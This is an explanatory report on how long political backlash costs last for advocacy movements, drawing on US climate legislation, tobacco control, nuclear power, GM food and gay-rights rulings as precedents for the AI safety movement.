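# Which costs of political backlash outlast a policy fight: climate, nuclear power, GM food and tobacco as precedents for AI safety

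## Backlash costs and the four policy fights

Policy backlash is resistance to a policy, or to an attempt to pass one, from people and organizations who feel threatened by it. Political scientists have studied it mostly as a danger to the policy, as when opponents organize and then repeal a new law, cut its funding or block its extension. Backlash can also damage the people who pushed for the policy. A movement (the groups, experts, donors and supporters who press for a policy) may leave a fight with fewer allies, less money or a discredited vocabulary, and may carry those losses into the next fight even if it won the last one.

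How long such losses last matters in practice to the AI safety movement (the researchers, groups and donors who press for measures against severe harm from advanced AI). The movement's own legislative fights are too recent to show this, but four older fights over US climate policy around 2009 and 2010, tobacco control, nuclear power, and genetically modified (GM) food offer some evidence.

### What counts as backlash

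Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, has the most developed theory of policy backlash. His *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) defined it as mobilization against a policy, during or after its enactment, that weakens the policy's supporters and makes the policy less likely to become entrenched or to expand. Earlier scholars of the postwar welfare state had noticed that programs such as Social Security create their own defenders, since people who receive a benefit will vote to keep it. Patashnik treats backlash as the opposite process, in which a policy creates its own opponents. Even if they fail to overturn it, they shape what happens the next time the subject comes up.

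A bill can provoke backlash without becoming law. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, widened the definition to cover any "change (or attempted change)" that meets widely noticed resistance. The paper's cases include the failed cap-and-trade bill, which would have set a legal limit on total emissions and divided it into permits that companies could buy and sell.

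Patashnik (2023) argues in *Countermobilization* that policies tend to provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements to which people are strongly attached. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, arguably did all three. It reduced payments to doctors and hospitals, penalized people who did not buy insurance, and set new standards that led insurers to cancel some customers' existing plans.

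A backlash requires more than a grievance. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of *Countermobilization*, aggrieved groups also need means, such as money and organization, and opportunities, which are plentiful in the American system because a group that fails with one set of officials can try another. Allies matter too. In the Trending Globally interview *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), Patashnik argued that a backlash is very likely to last when one party makes a policy its signature and the other rejects it entirely, because parties are good at keeping a fight going.

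Patashnik also thinks that backlash has spread. In a count of 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic issues that used the word between 1960 and 2019, its use peaked in the mid-1960s and again in the late 2010s. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights; by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade and immigration. The count is a rough indicator, as Patashnik acknowledges, and it partly reflects how popular the word is with journalists.

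Some scholars define backlash more narrowly. SoRelle doubts that the term is useful when an interest group mobilizes to avoid losing money, which interest groups do all the time, and suggests keeping it for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. Patterson (2023), in *Backlash to Climate Policy*, limits it to an abrupt and forceful reaction by many actors who want to reverse a policy, often by means that break established norms. Read strictly, that definition would exclude opposition to the cap-and-trade bill, since there was no policy to reverse. Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy backlash*, reviewed the climate literature and found that scholars used the word inconsistently, sometimes for reactionary behavior and sometimes for ordinary politics. They warned against forcing it into a single definition.

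In a comparison of movements, backlash means mobilization that the push for a policy provokes against the policy or its advocates. This excludes opposition that would have arisen anyway, however fierce.

### What a backlash cost is, and what it is not

A backlash cost is a reduction in the movement's later ability to act. People easily confuse it with other setbacks that happen at about the same time.

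In *Naming the Problem*, a long post-mortem on the climate bill, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argued that the attempt to pass it "did much to provoke and mobilize fierce enemies" and left them with more clout for later battles. This worried Skocpol more than the most obvious cost, the defeat itself. Skocpol found the defeat unsurprising because Senate rules required 60 votes and Democrats from coal and oil states had reasons to withhold theirs. Skocpol also called the collapse "a watershed not an interruption", which was partly a forecast because it was written in January 2013, two and a half years after the bill died.

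Backlash can hurt a policy's supporters even if the policy is never repealed. Republicans never managed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, although some of its most resented provisions are gone. Yet Patashnik credits the backlash against it with helping Republicans gain more than 60 House seats in the 2010 midterm elections. A government can also repeal a rule without weakening the rule's advocates.

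Those 60 seats are not a clean measure of backlash either, because public opinion ordinarily swings against whichever party holds the White House. Political scientists call this the thermostatic model. When policy gets too liberal for the average citizen, opinion moves in a conservative direction, and vice versa. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, add that citizens can respond this way without following policy, by inferring it from the president's party. The political science site Good Authority reports an index of policy preferences on which the American public in 2012 was about as conservative as at any time since 1952. The shift began as soon as Obama took office, but similar ones had occurred under Jimmy Carter and Bill Clinton, and opinion had moved left under Eisenhower and Reagan. *A Thermostatic Model of Congressional Elections* finds a large midterm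 penalty for the president's party even after allowing for policy and the traditional explanations. Climate advocates would therefore have suffered some of their 2010 losses even if they had never written a bill.

Industry lobbying raises the same difficulty. Coal companies had strong reason to fight a limit on carbon emissions, no matter who proposed it or how tactfully. Only the opposition that the push for a limit added, by making new enemies or giving old ones a popular following, should count as backlash. That added opposition is hard to isolate because voters do not always blame the right cause. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, IGCC (2025), describes coal towns that lost work when shale gas undercut coal, where voters blamed the Democratic Party and its environmental rules. In IGCC's account of a workshop on the subject, the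 political scientist Dustin Tingley advises scholars to separate the reaction against green policy from the wider agenda of far-right and populist movements, which can easily overwhelm it.

The Daily Northwestern's *Eric Patashnik talks politics in a partisan world* (2024) reports a lecture in which Patashnik said that the consequences of a backlash can sometimes "outlast the shocks" that caused it. In this report, a cost persists if it continues after the triggering fight (the campaign, bill or rule that set off the opposition) has ended, and goes beyond what would have happened anyway.

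### Four harms to a movement

An issue can become part of party identity, so that supporters of each party come to hold opposed views on it. This is called party sorting. If a mayor's party promotes a planned bicycle lane on all its leaflets, for example, residents who cycle to work but vote for the other side may start signing petitions against the lane, although the plan has not changed. Party sorting often follows an elite cue, a signal from a politician or party leader that followers or opponents use to form their own views. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of the label "Obamacare", which Republicans in Congress popularized because they understood that the president's name would make the law look more liberal. The law's central feature, the mandate to buy insurance, had come from the conservative Heritage Foundation. In Atkinson and colleagues' model, opinion follows the thermostatic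 pattern only on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides, so opinion on an issue that becomes partisan can also swing whenever the White House changes hands.

A term can become stigmatized, so that anyone who uses it loses support regardless of the policy it names. If a company once announced a "restructuring" and dismissed a fifth of its staff, the next manager to use the word will frighten people even if the plan is only to move some desks. According to Skocpol, political consultants after 2010 urged environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health and dependence on foreign oil, and to avoid mentioning global warming.

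Access is the ability to get a hearing from legislators, agencies or companies and to work with them on policy. Parents who attack a school principal in the local newspaper may get the timetable changed but not be invited to help draw up the next one. Skocpol thought something similar had happened to environmentalists by 2013, when many politicians had ideological and career reasons to shun them and their business allies. But a politician may refuse to meet a group out of party loyalty or because of something the group did, so it is hard to tell whether backlash or party sorting caused the loss of access.

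Donor retreat means that funders leave a cause. A shop that stops sponsoring an amateur football club after a public quarrel over the ground has retreated, but one that moves the same money from the men's team to the youth team has only changed its priorities for the club. It is hard for an outsider to tell from a single canceled grant which of the two has happened.

### The four fights

The climate movement wanted Congress to put a declining limit on US greenhouse gas emissions. In 2007, large environmental organizations and corporations formed the US Climate Action Partnership to push for cap-and-trade, and they expected Republican help. The bill that reached the House would have cut emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The House passed it by 219 votes to 212 on June 26, 2009, the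 date given in *DeGette Supports Revitalizing Our Economy With Clean Energy Legislation* (Office of Rep. Diana DeGette, 2009). ProPublica's *House Vote 477* records 8 Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. The Democratic dissenters largely reflected the worries of farming and coal-burning regions, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House*. Business lobbies, conservative advertisers and the new Tea Party protest movement then fought the bill hard, and in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on passing it.

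The fight over tobacco lasted much longer, and the tobacco control movement got most of what it asked for despite many defeats. After the US Surgeon General's 1964 report linked smoking to lung cancer, health charities and doctors, and later the states' attorneys general, pressed for warning labels, higher taxes, smoke-free workplaces, limits on advertising and federal regulation of cigarettes. The cigarette companies led the opposition. In many states they obtained preemption laws, which forbid lower levels of government to make their own rules, so a city could not adopt a stricter smoking ban than the state's. In 1997 the companies and attorneys general negotiated a national settlement that needed an act of Congress, but the Senate bill failed in June 1998. Forty-six states settled with the companies that November, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over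 tobacco products.

The movement against nuclear power wanted governments to stop approving reactors and, eventually, to close the ones already running. It grew in the 1970s, when the oil crisis was pushing countries such as France and Japan to build more reactors. It faced utilities, reactor manufacturers and the governments that had backed both. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 helped its case, as did the economics of nuclear power. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire opened a decade late and cost roughly seven times its original estimate, and cheap natural gas later undercut the reactors that were built, according to an opinion piece for the Boston public radio station WBUR (2023). The movement won outright in Germany, which closed its last three reactors in 2023. The debate there has since reopened, and in March 2026 the far-right party AfD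 proposed restarting nuclear power, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026).

From the first large commercial harvests in the mid-1990s, opponents of GM food, chiefly environmental and consumer groups, wanted bans, or at least strict approval rules and labels. Seed and chemical companies such as Monsanto opposed them. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018) found that these companies saw their work as humanitarian and good for the environment, so the public reaction largely surprised them. Their reputation for secrecy and aggression made things worse. American farmers went on to plant GM crops on a vast scale, while the European Union kept strict rules, which its highest court ruled in 2018 also covered gene editing. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament approved lighter regulation for some gene-edited plants (*Plants obtained by certain new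 genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the new regulation entered into force on July 16. It leaves the older GM rules in place for everything else.

### Stigma on a movement and stigma on a technology

The backlash did not hit the same side in all four fights. Climate and tobacco campaigners were trying to regulate established industries, which had employees, customers and allies in every legislature, and the backlash hit the campaigners. Opponents of nuclear power and GM food were attacking technologies that were not yet established, and the stigma fell mainly on the technology. The popular backlash Mohorčich describes is the opposition movement itself, and its targets are the companies.

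Kunreuther and Slovic (1999), in *Coping with Stigma*, describe how researchers extended the idea of stigma from people to technologies, places and products that the public regards as unduly dangerous. They argue that a contained reactor accident like the one at Three Mile Island may do less harm directly than through public reaction, which could interrupt or even shut down the whole industry and cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, a statistical study of reactor units proposed in the United States between 1970 and 2000, links firms' decisions to pull back to the intensity of the stigma, the amount of media exposure nuclear generation received, and how deeply the firm was involved in it.

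All of this was a success for anti-nuclear campaigners. Public unease about reactors lasted for decades, but it helped their movement, so it does not prove that backlash costs persist. It does suggest that a stigma can last once it has attached to something. Kunreuther and Slovic's explanation is that people build trust slowly and can lose it through a single mishap. The nuclear case does not show whether the same is true of a campaign's reputation.

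Blame that first falls on a product can later shift to the people who raised the alarm about it. Kunreuther and Slovic give a small example. In 1989 the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could cause cancer. Millions of Americans stopped buying apples, and growers claimed losses of more than $100 million. Several states then proposed laws that would let growers sue people who spread false information about farm products, and some states passed them.

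With nuclear power, the turn took decades and came only after climate change made plant closures look harmful. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in March 2026 that turning away from nuclear energy had been a "strategic mistake", according to Bloomberg's *EU Made ‘Mistake’ in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says* (2026), and noted that its share of Europe's electricity had fallen from a third in 1990 to about 15%. She was criticizing a policy, but others blame the anti-nuclear movement by name. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism* accuses the movement of complacency and argues that plant closures after Fukushima raised emissions in almost every case. A report covered in World Nuclear News' *Expansion of nuclear needs change in risk perception, report says* partly blames the movement's claims for an inaccurate public view of the risks. The Breakthrough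 Institute is a pro-nuclear think tank and World Nuclear News is an industry outlet, so their hostility is weak evidence that the movement has lost standing with anyone else.

The evidence on gene editing is even thinner. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) describes the new European rules as a model that large crop companies had long advocated and that campaign groups call deregulation by the back door. The campaigners lost that vote, but that alone doesn't show whether officials, donors or the public now think less of them.

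## How to tell a lasting cost from a passing one

Whether a fight caused a lasting cost depends on what would have happened without the fight. Nobody can observe that, but three questions can provide indirect evidence. Was the trend already under way before the fight? Did similar issues go the same way without such a fight? What sustains the cost now?

### Three tests

*Lawrence v. Texas* is a good case for testing ways to tell a lasting cost from a passing one. In that ruling, on June 26, 2003, the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against gay sex. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought homosexual relations should be legal had risen from 43% in 1977 to 60% in May 2003. It fell to 50% in July and stayed near that level through 2005.

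Support had been rising before June, so the ruling is a plausible cause of the decline. If support had already been falling, the ruling could at most have sped up the decline. But the May figure was a record and may have been partly luck, as record poll results often are. Gallup's *Public Shifts to More Conservative Stance on Gay Rights* cites two July polls that found the lower figure, so that result was probably not a fluke. A researcher therefore needs several readings from before the fight to establish a trend. Climate opinion is an even harder case, because Republicans and Democrats were already moving apart on global warming before the 2009 bill.

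To check whether a fight caused a fall in support, a researcher can compare the disputed issue with a similar one that had no fight. Civil unions may be a poor comparison here because the Court's ruling may well have hurt support for them too, even though it concerned only criminal law. Support for civil unions fell to its lowest point in the four years that Gallup had asked about them, and *Frame Spillover* (2018) describes similar declines across a range of gay and lesbian rights claims. A researcher who used civil unions as the comparison would have seen support fall on both issues and concluded that the ruling was not to blame. A good comparison has to be close enough to the disputed issue to share general shifts in opinion, such as the usual swing against the president's party, but far enough away that the fight did not affect it, and few issues meet both conditions.

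Comparing places is sometimes a better way to tell whether a cost lasts than comparing issues. McGill University describes a study by Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and their coauthors that tracked anti-gay bias over 12 years, using tests that about a million people took on a website. In states that legalized gay marriage themselves, bias then fell roughly twice as fast as before. In the 15 states that had not done so when the Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in 2015, bias had been falling but rose immediately after the ruling. The comparison is imperfect because those 15 states differed from the rest in more than their marriage laws. Hehman told the news site Inverse that he suspected the increase had since evened out, which would make it a passing cost.

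Resentment usually fades unless something renews it, so it helps to look for what is renewing it. A legislator who fears a primary challenger has to restate their opposition at every election. Groups that raise money on an issue, and media outlets whose audiences like hearing about it, have reasons to keep bringing it up. A law stays in force until someone repeals it. An agency that stopped inviting an organization to its meetings may keep leaving it out from habit, even after everyone has forgotten why. A cost should shrink once whatever sustains it is gone, so identifying what sustains it also helps predict how long it will last.

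After *Lawrence*, organized opposition probably played this part. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports that leaders of the Christian right formed a coalition in June 2003 to put bans on gay marriage on the ballot in 13 states, and worked closely with George W. Bush's reelection campaign. Support for legal gay relations recovered to 56% in 2006, after the election, and in 2007 Gallup described support for gay rights as springing back to the levels of early 2003. The timing fits this explanation but is only weak evidence for it. The recovery may also have been incomplete, since support might otherwise have risen above its early 2003 level.

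### Adding up a cost that fades

Suppose that a fight at first costs a movement an amount C per year, which could stand for lost donations or missed meetings with legislators, and that this yearly cost halves every h years. Then h is its half-life, and after t years the movement is losing C × 2^(−t/h) per year. Adding up the losses over T years gives a total of

C × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)),

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. The half-lives in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

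| Half-life of the cost | Total over 3 years | Total over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.9C | 2.8C |
| 20 years | 2.8C | 8.5C |

Over ten years, the slow-fading cost is about three times as large as the fast-fading one. Over three years, it is only one and a half times as large, because the difference has had little time to build up.

Initial severity matters more when the horizon is short. In another invented example, a stigmatized name does C of damage a year at first, with a half-life of 20 years, while a scandal starts at 2C a year with a half-life of 2 years. The scandal does more damage over three years (3.7C against 2.8C) but less over ten (5.6C against 8.5C), and the totals are equal a little after year five. A movement that expects the decisive events in its field within a few years, as many people in AI safety do, should therefore worry more about how severe a backlash is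 at first and less about how long it lasts.

The formula assumes that a cost shrinks steadily, and real ones may not. In the Gallup figures, the loss barely changed for two years, then six of the ten lost points came back in 2006. Some costs grow, for instance if each election replaces a few sympathetic legislators with opponents who are then hard to remove. A new fight can also revive a cost that seemed to be gone. The formula also counts every year the same, although losing access is much worse in the year when Congress writes the main law on a subject than in a quiet year.

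### Backlash that researchers looked for and did not find

Estimating how quickly a cost fades makes sense only if the cost exists, and observers often assume it does without checking. As the Supreme Court prepared to rule on same-sex marriage in 2015, commentators on both sides warned it against going too far too fast, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg publicly worried about backlash. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) had already tested the idea in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*. They counted a reaction as backlash only if a threat to the status quo turned opinion sharply against a policy or group and opinion stayed that way.

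In an online experiment, participants read one of four randomly assigned news stories. Two were made-up reports of Oregon legalizing gay rights, one through a court and the other through the legislature. The third was about a gay pride parade, and the fourth, for comparison, was about gun control. Participants then reported how warmly they felt toward gays and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them. If gay rights advances cause backlash, people who had just read about one should have been more hostile than people who had read about gun control, but they were not.

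The team also tested the effect of a real event. It surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, according to the University of California, Irvine. On June 26 the Supreme Court issued two heavily publicized rulings that favored gay rights. Within days the researchers gave the gun control story to a new sample, to see whether the rulings themselves had changed people's answers. They again found no backlash, either in the public as a whole or among groups inclined to dislike gays and lesbians. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) reported the same for evangelical Christians in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*.

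Why, then, did so many people think they had seen a backlash? In April 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court legalized gay marriage, which only about 27% of the public there supported. In November 2010 Iowans voted out three of the justices, the first to lose a retention vote in the 48 years the state had held them. The press widely called it a backlash.

*Elite Mobilization* has a different explanation. It distinguishes mass backlash, in which ordinary people turn against a group or policy, from elite-led mobilization, in which politicians, preachers and heads of organizations rouse people who already agreed with them. Funding for the Iowa campaign against the justices looks elite-led. It came from just six contributions, worth $990,851, and only about 18% of the money came from inside the state, compared with about 62% in comparable races elsewhere. By contrast, Roxanne Conlin, who lost that year's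 Senate race in Iowa by nearly 31 points, had 1,623 donors.

The votes also support this. The judges were on the back of the ballot, where many voters never look, and the campaign's advertisements and calls told religious conservatives to turn it over. In counties with many evangelicals, far fewer voters skipped the judges than in 2002. Meanwhile, a survey that began before the ruling found that support for gay marriage in Iowa grew from 27% to about 36% by March 2011. The researchers concluded that gay rights groups should not hold back for fear of turning the public against them.

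The evidence doesn't fully support the advice. The Iowa justices still lost their seats, and it hardly matters to the movement whether six donors or sixty thousand paid for the campaign. If backlash means any mobilization provoked by the push for a policy, then Iowa had one. The distinction still helps in judging how long a cost will last, because a movement has to persuade people again if the public has changed its mind, but when leaders have roused existing opponents, much depends on whether those leaders think the issue is worth another campaign.

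The two kinds are also hard to separate. Patashnik thinks backlashes usually combine grassroots pressure with direction from elites, and are "rarely wholly organic or completely contrived." The experiments could miss a backlash that needs leaders and time, because they measured opinion right after a news story or within days of a ruling. Bob Vander Plaats, a defeated candidate for governor of Iowa, launched the campaign against the state's justices sixteen months after their decision. *Elite Mobilization* also cites several earlier studies that found public opinion moving against gay rights after court rulings, including *Lawrence*, although it describes such changes as often fleeting.

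More recent polls are a stronger challenge. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts support for same-sex marriage at 65%, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. Most of the drop is among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37%. Support among independents fell six points, to 67%, while support among Democrats stayed at 87%. The 2015 ruling probably didn't cause the decline, since support kept rising for years after it. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders were pushing back against diversity programs. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that lawmakers in at least 11 states have introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, most of them unsuccessful.

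This looks like a new fight reviving an old hostility. It fits the theory that leaders start these fights, but many Republican voters seem to have changed their minds, which counts against the reassuring claim that the public won't follow their leaders.

### How long policies last

Policies can last much longer than these swings in opinion. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in referendums since 1900, all of which finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. The result of such a close vote is partly luck, so the measures that barely passed should have been much like the ones that barely failed beforehand. Any later difference between them is then an effect of having passed. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

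Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by roughly 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed proposals passed in the following years or decades, but after that very few more did. Freitas-Groff estimated the half-life of the effect at about 50 years and found a similar pattern across topics and political leanings.

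Freitas-Groff thinks the data are best explained by people no longer paying attention. Interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then drops, so the law stays in place whether or not today's voters would choose it. Policies on issues likely to get more attention after the vote were somewhat less persistent. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, had instead proposed that people who benefit from a policy adapt to it and so become more willing to pay to keep it. For example, a farmer who buys machinery because of a subsidy will fight harder for the subsidy next time. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies gain support in this way.

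These figures are a poor guide to how long the damage from backlash lasts. Laws stay in force after people forget about them, because repealing them takes work. The same forgetting should undo much of the damage done in passing a law, since grudges tend to fade unless people work to keep them up.

Freitas-Groff's study also did not measure what happened to the campaigners. It found faint signs that passing a measure could provoke a reaction, but it looked only at later votes on the same policy, so it would have missed any damage to the movement's other causes. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) comes a little closer to measuring the effect on campaigners, using local votes on land preservation. Municipalities where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, so a narrow defeat did not stop advocates from trying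 again. But few people bitterly oppose land preservation, and a harsher fight might have worn the advocates out.

A cost can last as long as a policy if someone benefits from maintaining it. According to *Elite Mobilization*, evangelical leaders discovered in the 1970s that opposing gay rights raised money and mobilized supporters, which gave them good reason to continue whether or not the public was paying attention. A cost can also last because it becomes law. If a city's smoking ban provokes the state into passing a preemption law, campaigners in every other city in the state lose the power to act locally, and the loss continues unless the law is overturned. A half-life of decades is a reasonable guess for a cost of this kind.

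## Partisan identity: climate policy before and after 2010

Both major candidates for president in 2008, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported cap-and-trade. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that by 2026, 82% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans thought that global warming was already having effects. The fight over the cap-and-trade bill came between those dates, but it was probably not the main cause of the split among voters. They were already far apart before Congress took up the bill, and most of the later widening came after 2016, years after the bill failed. The case that the fight did lasting damage is stronger for Republican politicians, although many of them had also begun to shift before 2009.

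### How the bill lost its Republicans

According to Skocpol, environmental groups counted on McCain to help find Republican votes in the Senate to offset the loss of coal- and oil-state Democrats. In 2003 and 2005 he had sponsored bills to cap emissions, but they won only 43 and 38 votes. By 2007 he was seeking the Republican nomination, and he voted against environmental groups' priorities even more often than his party's leaders in Congress did. He chose Sarah Palin, who doubted climate science, as his running mate. Skocpol suspects that McCain's environmentalist allies either missed the change or preferred not to see it.

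The Tea Party began in February 2009, four months before the House vote, and its first target was a plan to help homeowners who were in trouble with their mortgages. After Rick Santelli, a television commentator, attacked the plan, protests followed around the country, and conservative media and well-funded national groups encouraged them. Eventually about 900 local Tea Parties met regularly. In the summer of 2009, protesters crowded into the public meetings that members of Congress held back home and shouted at Democrats who had voted for the climate bill or supported health reform.

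Health reformers had built a network of unions, nurses and consumer groups in the states, and they could eventually use it to answer their opponents. Climate campaigners had put their effort into bargaining with companies and buying advertisements, and they managed only a few events that summer. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a special election for Ted Kennedy's old Senate seat in Massachusetts. One proposed compromise after another then collapsed. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, one of the last Republicans still negotiating, withdrew and blamed the Democrats' handling of immigration. McCain was fighting a primary challenge from a conservative radio host and stayed out of the negotiations. When the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on the bill in July, no Republican senator supported any version of it.

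Republican primary voters had meanwhile started to remove incumbents. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his runoff in June 2010 by 71% to 29%. He had voted against the cap-and-trade bill, and his vote for the 2008 bank bailout had also angered conservatives, though people often attribute his defeat to his taking climate change seriously. Mike Castle of Delaware, who did vote for the cap-and-trade bill, lost a Senate primary in September to a little-known Tea Party candidate, who then lost the general election.

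Of the eight House Republicans who had voted for the bill, only Castle lost a primary that year. Five others kept their House seats, and Mark Kirk won a Senate seat in Illinois after disowning his vote. Punishment was therefore fairly rare. Skocpol argues that a few prominent defeats were still enough to frighten everyone else. This is plausible, because an ambitious politician may drop a position that brings no reward even if the risk of losing is low.

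### Was 2010 a watershed?

Skocpol concludes that the failure "both expressed and deepened power imbalances" that worked against limits on carbon emissions. Only the deepening would be a backlash cost, because the imbalances that the failure expressed already existed.

Many environmentalists preferred other explanations. Some told Skocpol that the recession had made the bill impossible, and others argued more passionately that Obama could have passed it if he had put it ahead of health reform. Skocpol replies to both that health reform passed, although it faced the same recession, Senate and Tea Party. Its supporters also complained that Obama was too passive. The climate bill moved faster than health reform in 2009, and the White House helped gather votes for it in the House. When climate campaigners asked for more help, Obama's chief of staff told them to "get me some Republicans", and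 Skocpol doubts that any amount of presidential persuasion would have won any over.

The passage of health reform is good evidence that the recession did not doom every large reform, but weaker evidence that it did not matter to the climate bill. Health reform promised insurance to people who feared losing their jobs, while a carbon limit threatened to raise energy bills. Health reform could also pass with Democratic votes alone, and the climate bill could not, so the climate bill might have failed even with a network in the states as good as health reform's.

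Much of the new opposition would have arisen without the climate bill, which is a more serious problem for the watershed claim. The Tea Party predated the House vote, and Republican leaders had decided to oppose nearly everything Obama proposed because they expected no credit for cooperating. Skocpol also acknowledges that few voters had the environment in mind in November 2010, and that Democrats lost largely because the economy had not recovered and many of their younger and minority supporters stayed home. The House majority that took office in 2011 tried to strip the Environmental Protection Agency of its power over greenhouse gases, but it had won an election that had little to do with climate policy.

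The bill gave the Tea Party a target, and it gave companies and donors who already opposed carbon limits a popular following. This added to the opposition, so it fits the definition of backlash. The size of the effect is hard to judge, and the best available check is polls taken before and after the fight.

### What happened among voters

Every March, Gallup asks about a thousand Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, broke down the answers by party. These are the percentages who said that the effects had already begun:

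| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2012 | 40% | 65% | 25 |
| 2015 | 34% | 75% | 41 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |

The partisan gap grew by 22 points in the seven years before Obama's election. It grew by another seven points during the policy fight, but by 2012 it was smaller than before the fight began. The parties had also split early over the cause of warming. By 2008, the share blaming human activity was already 32 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

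The gap between the parties widened from 2008 to 2010 on all six of Gallup's climate questions, by five to nine points. A poll of a thousand people includes only a few hundred from each party, so a change of seven points on one question could easily be chance, but a wider gap on all six makes it more likely that the parties did move apart. Belief that warming had begun fell among Democrats too, which the partisan fight does not easily explain but the recession might.

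Two years after the bill failed, the partisan gap was back to its 2008 size or smaller on three of the six questions: whether warming had begun, whether humans were causing it, and how much people worried about it. The gap was still wider on the other three, and had grown most, from 21 points to 31, on whether most scientists believe that warming is happening. If the cap-and-trade fight did turn Republican voters against climate science, much of the effect had faded by 2012.

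The partisan gap on whether warming has begun later widened again, from 37 points in 2016 to 53 in 2021, according to Gallup (2021). Gallup's *Record-High 48% Call Global Warming a Serious Threat* puts it at 60 points in 2025, when 91% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought warming had begun. In 2026 it was 54. Nearly all the growth since 2008 thus came after Donald Trump's election, although Gallup's figures can be compared with those of Dunlap and colleagues only to within a few points (they put the 2016 gap at 34). Gallup thought Trump was the most obvious reason for the widening, according to Gizmodo's *Americans' Views on Global Warming Are a Hot Mess* (2018).

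Democrats account for much of this later growth. In the first year of Trump's presidency the share of them who thought warming had begun jumped nine points, to 82%, as Mother Jones' *Donald Trump Might Be Making Climate Denial More Popular* (2018) reports. How much they account for depends on the question:

- On whether warming has begun, the gap grew by about 20 points between 2008 and 2026. Democrats rose by about 6 and Republicans fell by about 14.
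- On whether humans are the main cause, it grew by about 30 points over the same period. Democrats rose by about 18 and Republicans fell by about 12.
- On worry, Gallup compares averages for two periods. From 2009 to 2016, 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about warming. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, so Democrats supplied 20 of the 24 points.

Pew Research Center's polls show no decline over the past decade in the share of Republicans who blame human activity for warming. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that this share was 20% in 2016 and 21% in 2026, while the Democratic share rose from 66% to 75%. Pew's percentages are lower than Gallup's partly because Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are not sure. Pew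 counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

The partisan gap on an issue can grow without a movement losing support overall. In both 2008 and 2026, 61% of Americans thought that the effects of warming had begun, and the share who blamed human activity rose from 58% to 64%. The climate movement lost Republicans and gained other people, which makes it harder to pass climate laws in the Senate, where most laws need 60 votes.

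### How politicians move their followers, and their opponents

Few people can judge climate science for themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that on such subjects they rely on shortcuts, especially signals from the party they prefer. If so, the people who follow politics most closely should be the most divided, because they receive the most signals.

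Between 2009 and 2016, according to Dunlap and colleagues, 64% of Democrats without a college degree and 81% of those with one thought that warming had begun. Among Republicans, a degree made almost no difference (35% and 36%). Republicans who said they understood global warming very well were less likely to believe in it than those who said they did not.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether Republicans who doubt climate change simply distrust science. The paper compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which scientists agree and many conservatives don't. Conservatives who followed the news closely were much more likely to doubt global warming, but no more or less likely to doubt evolution. Their doubts about evolution must come from somewhere else, such as religion, and have little to do with politicians.

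The timing also supports Tesler's argument. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about it. Tesler also found that the United States was the only country where interest in politics predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. In a survey experiment, Americans' answers suggested that they would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a similar shift in Congress on evolution would make no difference.

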